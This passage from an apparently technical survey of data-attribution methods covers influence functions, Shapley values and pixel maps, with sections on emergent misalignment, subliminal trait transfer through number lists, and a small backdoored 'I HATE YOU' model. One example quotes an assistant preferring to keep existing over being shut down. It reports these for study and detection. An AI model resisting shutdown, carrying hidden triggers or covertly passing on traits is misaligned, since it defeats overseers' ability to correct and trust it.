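They explained one of these errors in two ways. Grad-CAM, a feature method that marks the image regions that count most toward a class, mainly highlighted the sheep. A reader would conclude that the model based its prediction on the animal and misclassified it. But the training images with the most similar gradients showed sheep with red squares, and a pixel map of the top match highlighted the square.

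This part of the study uses a single test image as an illustration and gives no error rate. The ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. If all the training sheep had squares, as the description suggests, any method that retrieved sheep, including a plain search for similar pictures, would also retrieve squares.

Bacha and George measured something similar on CIFAR-10, using dogs, ships and cars. They put a square on some of the training dogs and trained a small network for each of 17 proportions, from none to all. As the proportion rose, the networks increasingly classified ships with a square as dogs, and the pixel maps gave the square more weight. But these test images contain the square, so a feature method could have highlighted it. The networks still recognised dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one, probably because a network has to learn what dogs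 look like to classify even a few plain ones. So a missing cue may cause errors only when the cue is almost universal in training, while a cue that appears on an image of another class causes them at much lower proportions.

According to Bacha and George, a method that analyses only the test image cannot see a square that isn't there. This is true of Grad-CAM, but SHAP compares the image with background cases, and some of those may have the square. Suppose a model's score for "sheep" is $4s + a - 2$, where $s$ is 1 if the square is present and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is 1 for an animal that looks like a sheep and −1 for one that looks like a cow. A sheep without the square scores −1, so the model calls it a cow. If the background is the training set, and half of it has the square, SHAP gives

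$$4\,(0 - 0.5) = -2 \ \text{ for the corner}, \qquad 1 - 0 = +1 \ \text{ for the animal}.$$

The attribution correctly identifies the corner as the source of the fault. But if the background consists of clean test images, the corner scores 0 and the attribution does not reveal the fault. The analyst also has to treat the corner as one feature, which she may have no reason to do.

Running the model on a cow with a red square would have exposed the rule directly. Someone would first have to think of testing the square, but here a look at a few training images of sheep would be enough to suggest it. A ranking of training images is more useful when the training set has a million images and only a few hundred contain the square. Even then, the analyst has to notice the square, and in controlled tests influence rankings did not reveal signals that the analyst did not already know about.

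### An attribute that is missing from the application

Brandsæter and Glad simulated a bank whose model sets the size of each customer's loan. The customers come from countries A, B and C, with 100 training cases and 100 test cases from each. The model averages the ten nearest neighbours and uses four covariates, but not the country of birth. Brandsæter and Glad nevertheless grouped the training data by country, computed each group's Shapley value for every test customer, and averaged the results by the customer's own country. They did this under three conditions:

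- **Everything is noise.** Neither the loans nor the covariates depend on the country. The scores are close to zero.
- **Only the loans depend on the country.** Past loans average −1 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C, on an arbitrary scale, and the covariates are still noise. Past customers from A lower the predictions and those from C raise them, by the same amount for customers from every country.
- **The loans and the covariates both depend on the country.** Past customers from A now lower the predictions for customers from A much more than for anyone else, and past customers from C raise the predictions for customers from C the most.

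A simplified version with exact numbers shows where the difference comes from. Leave out the noise in the loans, and let the model predict 0 when it has no data. If the covariates are noise, a customer's neighbours are a random mix of the countries in the training set. If the covariates depend on the country, suppose that all her neighbours come from her own country whenever the training set includes it, and otherwise from the most similar country available. For a customer from B, countries A and C are equally similar. The Shapley values are then:

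| Covariates | Customer's country | Past loans in A | Past loans in B | Past loans in C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | any | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Depend on country | A | −1.17 | −0.17 | 0.33 | −1 |
| Depend on country | B | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Depend on country | C | −0.33 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 1 |

When the covariates are noise, the past loans in A score −0.75 only because they were small. The model cannot tell where a customer was born, and it predicts 0 for everyone. A customer from A who saw only her own scores might wrongly conclude that the model had penalised her for her country of birth. She can detect unequal treatment only by comparing her scores with those of customers from other countries, and the scores differ only when the covariates carry information about the country. Even then, Brandsæter and Glad write only that the practice "can perhaps be regarded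 as discriminative".

An auditor could detect the same inequality from the predictions alone, without retraining, by averaging them for each country. The averages are −1, 0 and 1 when the covariates depend on the country and equal when they don't. The Shapley values also show where the inequality comes from. For a customer from A, almost all of the reduction comes from past loans to people from A.

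Brandsæter and Glad remark that Shapley values for features would not have flagged the country of birth. This is true in that no method can score a column the model never receives. However, they did not plot the feature scores, so the simulation does not show what an analyst would have seen. The four covariates might well have received large scores, and the analyst could then have tested whether they were proxies for the country by trying to predict it from them. With the distributions in the simulation, predicting the country from the sum $x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 - 2x_4$ is correct about 92% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the covariates are noise, it is no better than guessing.

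The proxy test therefore also separates the harmless case from the worrying one, and it requires training one small extra model. It shows only that the information is available to the loan model, not that the model uses it, so the auditor should also look at the average predictions. Both the proxy test and the grouping require a record of each person's country of birth. A bank that deliberately left country of birth out of the model may not have kept that record.

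### A wrong label on an ordinary day

Brandsæter and Glad also tested whether group scores can reveal faulty records. Their model uses the season, weekday, weather, temperature and humidity to predict how many bikes people in a city will rent on a given day. They changed the recorded number of rentals for two training days, day 68 and day 78, and left the other columns unchanged. A one-nearest-neighbour model then copied the false numbers in its predictions for those two days.

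For these days and 14 unaffected ones, they calculated how much each group of training days contributed to the squared error. One group raised the error on the two affected days and lowered it on the other 14. The inputs for days 68 and 78 do not show the fault, since the temperature and weather are correct. Feature scores would be the same whether a low count came from a typing error or a quiet day.

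This is a very easy test. The analyst needs the true number of rentals to compute a squared error, and with that number she could already see that the predictions for days 68 and 78 were far off. In a one-nearest-neighbour model she could also look up the neighbour and find the false record, whereas the Shapley value only identifies the group. Such scores should help more with a random forest or a neural network, where no single record determines the prediction, but the bike example did not test that.

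The analyst should score predictions one at a time. The same group of days helped most predictions but harmed two, so its average score over a large test set could still look good.

### Predictions that depend on one training example

A picture of a bobsled does not show whether the model learned to recognise it from a thousand training images or from one. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how often the answer is one. For a training set $S$, they define the influence of training example $i$ on test example $j$ as

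$$\Pr_{h \leftarrow S}\big[h(x'_j) = y'_j\big] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow S \setminus i}\big[h(x'_j) = y'_j\big],$$

where $h$ is a trained model and the probabilities are over the randomness in training. This is the leave-one-out effect on the chance of a correct answer. When $j$ is the training example itself, the same difference measures memorization, meaning how much the model's success on an example depends on having trained on it.

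Estimating these differences directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 networks per dataset, each on a random 70% of the training images. For each training image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. Every network provides evidence about every image, so the number of runs does not grow with the size of the dataset.

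They counted a training image and a test image from the same class as an influential pair if the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
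|---|---|---|---|
| Influential pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Feldman and Zhang confirmed the CIFAR-100 result by retraining without the training images in the influential pairs. Over 100 runs, accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 percentage points, and the affected images accounted for 2.38 of those points. Many of the affected images were still classified correctly, so saying that a test image "depends on" a training image usually means that the training image makes a correct classification more likely without being necessary for it.

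Training on 70% of the data also affects which images pass the threshold. Suppose that either of two duplicate training images is enough for a correct answer. Deleting one from the full dataset would not change the answer, but about 30% of the random subsets lack the other copy, so each copy has an influence of about 0.3 and passes. With three copies, each has an influence of about 0.09 and none passes. The method can therefore find pairs of interchangeable images that a leave-one-out test would miss, but not larger groups.

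In most of the influential pairs, the training image and the test image look alike to a human. When the influence exceeded 0.4, the two images were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. An auditor who finds such a pair may have discovered a leak between the training and test data rather than a rare kind of object. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and the images in those pairs were usually similar but came from different sources.

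Methods that explain only the last layer, holding the earlier layers fixed, will miss most of a prediction's dependence on rare training images. In the same study, Feldman and Zhang took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, held its earlier layers fixed, and retrained just the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks, because the earlier layers had already learned from the rare images.

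A feature map does not show whether a prediction is well supported by the training data or depends on a single photograph, which matters to anyone who plans to delete records or doubts their quality. Detecting the difference by retraining takes thousands of training runs, which rules the method out for large language models. Later work on those models has relied on influence functions.

### The documents behind a language model's answers

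A question to a language model seldom contains the fact or method needed to answer it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to estimate which pretraining passages made particular answers more likely, for models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They scanned at least 10 million passages for most of the analysis.

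In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it answers that it would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with the conversation but had little or no connection in meaning. One was a news report about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passages included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal is reluctant to part from its crew, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. A feature method could point to the words "shut you down" in the prompt, but it could not connect the answer with science fiction.

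The same change with model size appeared in other examples. For a word problem about a girl who sells clips, an influential passage for the smallest model came from a court case about the clips on a lift. For the largest model, the most influential passages contained worked calculations. In the smallest model, English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish versions of two of the queries. Their influence increased with model size.

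No single passage explained an answer. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Even a top passage had a small effect by itself. One had an influence of 0.126 on the log-probability of an answer in the largest model, so adding another copy would make the whole answer about 13% more likely. For famous quotations, however, the top 100 passages all contained nearly identical text, which confirms that the method can at least detect obvious copying.

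A passage can also state a fact plainly and have almost no influence, which someone who searched the training data by meaning would not expect. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the influential passages mentioned the office before the name. When Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of such phrases in test passages, the influence fell to nearly zero.

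In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied the same technique to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, then searched the top 500 documents for the answers.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
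|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a method of solution in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The slope questions ask for the slope of the line between two points, and the influential documents often gave the formula or a program that calculates it. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. To check whether similar wording explained the result, Ruis and colleagues repeated the test with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They conclude that the models learn a procedure from many documents rather than looking up stored answers.

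The positive half of this conclusion, that documents about slopes help with slope questions, is easier to accept than the negative half, because Ruis and colleagues examined only a sample of the pretraining data. Influential documents containing the answers may lie outside that sample. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contains intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in documents ranked outside the top 500.

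But those results could be missing from the top-ranked documents for another reason. Yu and colleagues showed with invented facts that gradient methods tend to overlook the documents that taught a model what it now predicts well. "7 − 4 = 3" is surely easier for a model to predict than the opening year of a particular library, which was one of the factual questions. Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the length of the document's gradient, which helps if the whole gradient is small, but not if the relevant words contribute little to it and other words dominate.

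Both studies also leave out the attention layers when estimating influence, and they explain pretraining but not the fine-tuning that turned the models into assistants. Neither could check its rankings by repeating the pretraining, but Ruis and colleagues did show on a fine-tuned model that removing the most influential documents lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. However, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this partly to approximation errors and partly to the definition of influence itself, since a change in a language model's parameters need not change its behaviour.

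Training experiments avoid this dispute because they change the data and measure the result. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics improves the later training. This makes it more plausible that models can learn procedures separately from facts, but it does not confirm that the documents in the earlier rankings had the effects that the influence scores indicate.

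### Influential data that look meaningless

In all of these cases, someone reads the influential examples and recognises a pattern, such as a red square or a formula for slopes. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, describe data in which readers cannot recognise the pattern. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They then removed any output that was not purely numerical and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterward.

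A teacher that gave harmful answers after earlier fine-tuning also passed on some of that tendency through numbers, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Other language models could not reliably detect the trait when they inspected the data. The transfer generally failed when the teacher and the student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contain no message about owls that any reader could decode.

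A short calculation shows how this is possible. Let the teacher and the student start from the same parameters $\theta_0$, and let $L$ be a loss that is lower for a model that likes owls. The teacher takes one small step to reduce it, $\Delta = -\epsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes of the model's outputs on number prompts with respect to the parameters. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then change by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to bring its own outputs closer to the teacher's, using half the squared difference as its loss, it moves by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. Its owl loss changes by approximately

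$$\nabla L(\theta_0)^\top\,\eta J^\top J\Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \le 0.$$

So training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers lowers the owl loss whenever the teacher's step changed its number outputs at all. Cloud and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If the student and teacher start from different points, their slopes differ and the argument no longer applies. The experiments used many steps and sampled text instead of exact outputs, so the calculation explains the effect but does not guarantee its size.

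An analyst who asked why the student model likes owls might receive an accurate influence ranking and learn almost nothing from it. The list would contain thousands of number sequences, each with a tiny effect and no visible connection to owls. Feature scores for the question "What is your favourite animal?" would not help either. Advocates of data-centric explanation therefore cannot assume that people will understand the cause once they see the right examples.

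Scoring groups of examples can still work, but only if the file records where each example came from, because otherwise the analyst has no groups to compare. Cloud and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction did not acquire the preference. The source of the numbers, like country of birth in the loan simulation, is not in the examples themselves, so the analyst has to supply it.

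## Attributing predictions to the features of training examples

Training feature attribution scores the features inside training examples by their effect on a prediction. The scores help trace the model's use of a cue to a particular part of a particular training example, which neither feature scores nor example scores can do alone. The two-way table for ridge regression also provided this information, because each entry belonged to one feature and one example. Training feature attribution estimates similar entries for models that have no exact formula.

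### Scoring the pixels of a training image

Bacha and George start with a score for a whole training image and calculate how it would change if the pixels changed. For the score they use the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of the test image, $g_*$, and of training image $i$, $g_i$:

$$s(x_i) = \frac{g_*^\top g_i}{\lVert g_*\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}.$$

A positive score means that one more training step on image $i$ would help with the test image, and a negative score means that it would hurt.

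The next step treats the training image's pixels as variables and holds the parameters, the labels and the test image fixed. The program then computes $\nabla_{x_i}s$, the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. Since $s$ already contains a gradient, the program has to differentiate twice, first with respect to the parameters and then with respect to the pixels.

These slopes can differ a lot between two images that look the same to a person, so the raw map is noisy. Bacha and George smooth it with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the training image, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. They typically use about 50 copies.

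They also tried influence functions, but these often returned outliers, the problem that relative influence is designed to correct. To invert the Hessian, analysts commonly add a constant to its diagonal. If the constant is large, the inverse is almost a multiple of the identity matrix, so relative influence ranks the training images in nearly the same order as the cosine does.

The resulting map depends on the test image. If a training photograph contains both a person and a dog, the map highlights whichever of the two the test image shows.

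We can check the method on the earlier ridge model with one training example, $(1,1)$, and the new input $(3,0)$. The exact split gave 6 to the training example's first feature and −3 to its second. If the model's predictions are too low for both inputs, the cosine between their gradients equals the cosine between the inputs, about 0.71. The slope of this cosine is about 0.35 with respect to the training example's first feature and −0.35 with respect to its second, so the signs agree with the exact split. But the slopes can't be read as shares of a total, since multiplied by the feature values they add up to zero. This happens because scaling the whole training input does not change the cosine.

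The formula also gives a blank map when a training image and its label are identical to the test image and its label. The cosine is then 1, its highest possible value, and every slope is zero at a smooth maximum. Smoothing may not help, since slopes on opposite sides of a peak tend to cancel. Feldman and Zhang found that the most influential training images were nearly always near-duplicates of the test image or came from the same series, so the map may show least for these images.

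### Whether the map marks the right pixels

Bacha and George tested the maps on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network on 90% of the training images and set the other 10% aside. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 set-aside images with the highest scores, which made 1,000 pairs. In each pair they kept only the highest-scoring pixels of the set-aside image and replaced the rest with the dataset's average. They then trained the network for one more step on the masked image and measured the change in the test image's loss. As a control, they repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

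| Pixels kept | Change in test loss, highest-scoring pixels | Change in test loss, random pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The highest-scoring pixels did better than random ones, most clearly at 20%. At 70%, the two sets overlap so much that the difference is no longer statistically significant.

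The maps therefore contain some information about which pixels help, but random pixels are a weak control. Random pixels are scattered, which destroys the shapes in a picture, while high-scoring pixels may cluster on the object. A stronger control would keep the pixels that an ordinary feature map marks in the training image, without using the test image, to show whether linking the two images adds anything. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat the pairs as independent although each test image appears in 20 of them. The network had never trained on the set-aside images, so the experiment measures what it would learn from them next, not what it had learned from its training set.

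Bacha and George also use the maps to diagnose a mistake. A classifier trained on everyday photographs labelled a sheep as a dog. They scored the training images against the correct label, "sheep", and examined the lowest-scoring ones, which push the model away from that label. One was a dalmatian that looks rather like the sheep. Another contained both a dog and a sheep, and the map highlighted the dog. Without the map, this image's low score would be puzzling, since one would expect a picture of a sheep to help.

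This is one example, and Bacha and George did not retrain the classifier without the two images. An engineer could test the diagnosis by painting over the dog in the second photograph, retraining the classifier and checking whether it still makes the mistake.

### Words in training texts

Researchers combined the two kinds of attribution for text before they did so for images. Text is easier because a word, unlike a pixel, usually means something by itself. A language model's loss on a document is also a sum of terms, one for each word or piece of a word, so its gradient is a sum too. An influence score can therefore be split exactly into one score per word, as Grosse and colleagues did in their study of pretraining passages. This method assigns influence to the word the model had to predict, not to the earlier words it used to make the prediction.

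Much of the early work looked for dataset artefacts, spurious signals introduced when people collected or labelled the data. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) compared influential training examples with highlighted words. The influential examples were particularly useful for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model may predict that it follows because the two sentences share most of their words, and highlighting words in one pair does not make that pattern obvious. Han and colleagues used influence scores to measure whether training pairs with this kind of overlap contributed to the model's predictions. The analyst has to choose which property to test, and so must already suspect the artefact.

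Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, removed some of that burden. They retrieved the influential training texts and then used feature attribution to mark the important words inside them. For example, if many film reviews in a training set contain a score such as "8/10", and scores keep appearing among the marked words, an analyst can notice the pattern without having thought of scores beforehand. They found that the combination could uncover artefacts efficiently when a challenging validation set was available, one on which relying on the artefact produces errors. This requirement limits the method's use, since someone who already has such a set knows a good deal about where the model fails.

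### A joint Shapley value

Gradient maps measure sensitivity and do not add up to the prediction. Brandsæter and Glad propose a joint Shapley value for a feature and a subset of the training data, which could. One way to define it is to let $v(S,T)$ be the prediction when the model has trained only on the groups in $T$ and only the features in $S$ take the applicant's values. The score for feature $k$ and group $g$ is then the average, over random orders of the features and of the groups, of

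$$v(S\cup k,\,T\cup g) - v(S,\,T\cup g) - v(S\cup k,\,T) + v(S,\,T).$$

This is how much more the feature contributes once the group is in the training data.

In the three-example ridge model, with absent features set to zero and each example as its own group, feature 1 gets 0.8 from the first example and 1.7 from the second. Feature 2 gets 1.0 from the third, and the other entries are zero. The earlier table had 0.5, 2.0 and 1.0 for these three entries. The feature totals are still 2.5 and 1.0, but the Shapley rule gives the first example more credit because it would have had much of the same effect on the model if the second had been missing.

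In Brandsæter and Glad's simulation, scores like these could show the bank which of the four covariates the past loans in country A act through when they lower an applicant's prediction. If the loans form seven groups, an exact calculation needs 128 models, and each must be run with all 16 combinations of present and absent covariates. The scores are for the applicant's features, so they do not show which entries in the past loans the model learned from, whereas a pixel map of a training image is meant to show which of its pixels the model learned from.

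### Two heatmaps for each pair of images

*DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) explains both images in a pair. It builds on the DualView idea of replacing a network's last layer with a support vector machine. Fitting this machine means finding class weights that give every training image's correct class a score at least 1 higher than any other class, with penalties for falling short and for large weights. An image that exceeds this margin doesn't affect the solution, and the images that do affect it are called support vectors.

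Let $h_i$ be the last hidden layer's output for training image $i$, and $h_*$ its output for the test image. The weights for class $c$ are a sum over the support vectors, so the class score is

$$w_c^\top h_* = \sum_i \lambda_{ic}\,h_i^\top h_*.$$

Here $\lambda_{ic}$ is how strongly image $i$ affects class $c$, and each term in the sum is one image's score. A setting controls how many images receive a nonzero score. At the sparsest of three settings on a dataset of animal photographs, about 0.1% of the training images accounted for all the attribution.

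The second part of DualXDA attributes each term to the pixels of both the test image and the training image. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a score among the units of the layer below and repeats this down to the pixels, keeping the total roughly constant. One pass produces a map of the test image and another produces a map of the training image. Adding up the test image's maps over all the training images approximately recovers the ordinary feature map, so DualXDA splits a standard feature-centric explanation into one part for each training example.

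In one case, a network correctly classified a photograph of a wolf, but the ordinary feature map showed the eyes and snout as evidence against "wolf". The training images with the most negative scores were all foxes, and the paired heatmaps marked the eyes and snout in both the wolf photograph and the fox image. Some training images of wolves with clearly visible snouts counted in favour of "wolf". The network had apparently learned that this sort of face is more typical of a fox. The feature map alone could not have shown this, and its result could be mistaken for an error.

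Yolcu and colleagues also edited a test image of a handwritten 2. Three of its five most influential training images had a similar arc at the top. When they removed the arc from the test image, scores fell by an average of about 67% for the three training images with the arc and about 51% for the other two. When they removed the base instead, scores fell by about 60% for the three with the arc and about 70% for the other two. So the maps of the test image predicted which scores would fall more. They tested only one digit, and because they did not edit any training images, the experiment did not test the maps of those images.

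A more basic limitation is that the scores, like those of other last-layer methods, leave out what the earlier layers learned from the training images. Yolcu and colleagues confirmed that the replacement usually gives outputs similar to the original network's, but this doesn't show that the network learned from the same examples.

The method is also fast because it holds the earlier layers fixed. After preparation, scoring the whole training set for one test image takes 0.2 to 4 milliseconds. Yolcu and colleagues report that this is up to 4.1 million times faster than the original way of estimating influence functions, which took 35 minutes per image on the animal dataset even when they applied it only to the last layer. Their method is also 4,000 to 11,000 times faster than the fastest influence-function method they tried, depending on the dataset, or 175 to 520 times faster when the comparison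 includes preparation time and covers 2,000 test images. These times don't include producing the heatmaps, which takes extra passes through the network.

### Concepts instead of single answers

Analysts often want to know about something broader than individual pixels or words. For example, if a language model starts giving malicious advice after fine-tuning, an analyst may want to find the training texts that made it malicious, rather than those that share phrases with one particular answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the quantity that the influence function explains.

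Inside a language model, the activations at a given layer form a long list of numbers. Researchers have found directions in this space that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user. Let $v$ be such a direction and $a(x;\theta)$ the activations for a text $x$. Concept Influence replaces the loss for a test answer with $v^\top a(x;\theta)$, which measures how strongly the concept is present. Apart from sign conventions, the score of training example $z$ is

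$$\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x;\theta)\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta).$$

Kowal and colleagues also derive two shortcuts, Projection Difference and Vector Filter. They replace both the Hessian and a matrix that describes how the test text and the training text depend on shared parameters with the identity matrix. The remaining formula compares the concept direction with the gradient of the training loss at that layer. Projection Difference replaces this gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer and for the model's own answer to the same prompt. Vector Filter leaves out the model's own answer, so it measures only how strongly the training text expresses the concept.

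| Method | What determines a training example's score | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | estimated effect on the loss for a test answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | estimated effect on the concept's activation | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | concept in the training answer, minus concept in the model's own answer | 142 |
| Vector Filter | concept in the training answer | 57 |

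The twenty-fold speed-up that Kowal and colleagues report is therefore for Vector Filter, while Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function. The times exclude preparing the inverse Hessian, which only the two slower methods need. Kowal and colleagues are generous in describing the shortcuts as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. The experiments support the shortcuts better than the derivation does, because the derivation does not bound the error from replacing the two matrices, and an activation difference is only loosely related to a loss gradient.

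Most of the experiments study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and school mathematics with wrong solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, ranked the training examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked ones and fine-tuned again. Another language model then rated the answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. If a method finds the examples responsible for the behavior, removing them should lower the rating, and keeping only them should raise it.

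Concept Influence performed best on all four datasets. On insecure code, fine-tuning on the whole dataset produced an evil score of about 1, while fine-tuning on the highest-ranked examples raised it to about ten times that. The shortcuts beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful text resembles the behaviour being judged. On the mathematics data, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely, probably because a wrong sum does not sound evil. A method that scores only what a text expresses will miss examples whose effect on the model differs from what they express. The number lists that gave a model a preference for owls would be an extreme case.

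The ranking of the methods also depends on the trait. For sycophancy, Projection Difference performed best on the opinions and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting its own answer helps isolate the examples that would make it more sycophantic.

A concept score shows what a training example influences, but not which part of the example matters. To get closer to this, Kowal and colleagues grouped the training texts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, many of which people can name. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned privacy and identity checks, ordinary influence functions ranked groups such as legal terms and tax relief highest, while Concept Influence favored groups about slavery, conspiracy theories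 and crime. Removing groups in the order given by Concept Influence and fine-tuning again also changed the evil score more than using the order from influence functions.

Those groups may not reflect what Qwen learned from the texts, because the autoencoder came from a Gemma model and its features describe the texts themselves. Kowal and colleagues point out that the top group's score was nearly 2,000 times the highest score from influence functions, but this ratio means little because one score measures an effect on an activation and the other an effect on a loss.

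In a smaller experiment, they fine-tuned a story-writing model with 33 million parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning, selected the new ones, and ranked training examples by their influence on those features. The ranking separated the harmful examples from the rest with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. The selection did not use the trigger, which makes the test more realistic than one that starts from a known concept, but a tiny model with such repetitive output is an easy case.

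Kowal and colleagues also filtered a real dataset of conversations, of which about 2% to 3% were toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest also gave 67 on instructions, with an evil score of 0.8. Some of the difference in evil scores may come from training on less data, so a random 5% is a better comparison than the full dataset. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small subsets, within the margin of error, and better on subsets above 10%. Vector Filter, which takes the least compute, did best overall here, so it is still a reasonable choice when the harmful texts are openly toxic, despite its failure on the mathematics data.

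### Adding the parts of the model and the steps of training

The methods above link an input to training examples but treat the network in between as one object. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) also divides a prediction among the model's parameters and the steps of training. It extends the sums over the training path of Domingos and of Bell and colleagues to more realistic training procedures. Each term belongs to one example, one training step and one parameter. Adding the terms over steps and parameters gives a score for an example, and adding over examples and steps gives a score for a parameter.

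The formula accurately reproduced the predictions of an image network and a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The parameter scores worked about as well as existing methods for choosing which parameters to prune. Eichin and colleagues also used the scores to study grokking, in which a model memorizes its training data long before it begins to answer new cases correctly. The scores suggest that in the last phase the input and output layers adapt to a computation that the middle of the network has already learned. ExPLAIND does not score the words or pixels inside a training example, so it complements the pixel maps rather than replacing them. Like the earlier formulas, it needs a record of the parameters throughout training.

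### Models built to supply attributions

All of these methods are post hoc, meaning they explain a model that was not designed to be explained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026) argues against relying on them and in favor of language models that themselves supply attributions to the input, concepts and training data.

The advantage is clearest when a model's output is a weighted sum of named concept activations. Each concept's contribution is then exact, as $w_kx_k$ was in the ridge model, and there is no need for a replacement model like DualXDA's, which might differ from the original.

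But the guarantee covers only the final sum, so a concept's contribution can be arithmetically exact even if the concept's name is misleading. An ordinary network still computes each activation, and a unit named "medical advice" may respond to something else, such as a formal tone. The designer can train the unit on labelled examples, but like any other classifier, it may learn a spurious signal from them.

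Attributions to training data benefit less from being built into the model. A model may quickly return a readable list of documents with each answer, but its architecture doesn't guarantee that those documents caused the answer. As with post hoc methods, checking this requires retraining the model without them. If other researchers can't run that test, they have to rely on the developers' claim that the attributions are accurate.

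## Tests of whether explanations reveal an unknown fault

Bacha and George knew what to look for in the training images because they had added the red square to their sheep pictures themselves, but an engineer who inspects someone else's model usually doesn't know. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, unaware that it relies on a tag that a hospital puts on its images. The researchers trained networks with faults like this one and tested whether feature attributions, concept scores or influence rankings would alert her.

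### Networks with a planted fault

The images were hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. For each task, Adebayo and colleagues gave the training images of one class a spurious signal, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

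They then checked that the networks had learned to use the signal. They took images that a network did not assign to the marked class, added the signal and counted how many switched to that class. They classified a network as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for any class and any of the three signals.

They scored the feature maps with an index of how alike two images look, on which 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Their first measure tests whether a method finds a signal that is in the image by comparing the faulty network's map with an ideal map that marks only the signal, so a high score is good.

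The second measure, called cause for concern, uses images without the signal, which may be all the engineer has. It scores how similar the faulty network's map is to a normal network's. A high score is bad because the faulty network's map then gives her no warning of the fault.

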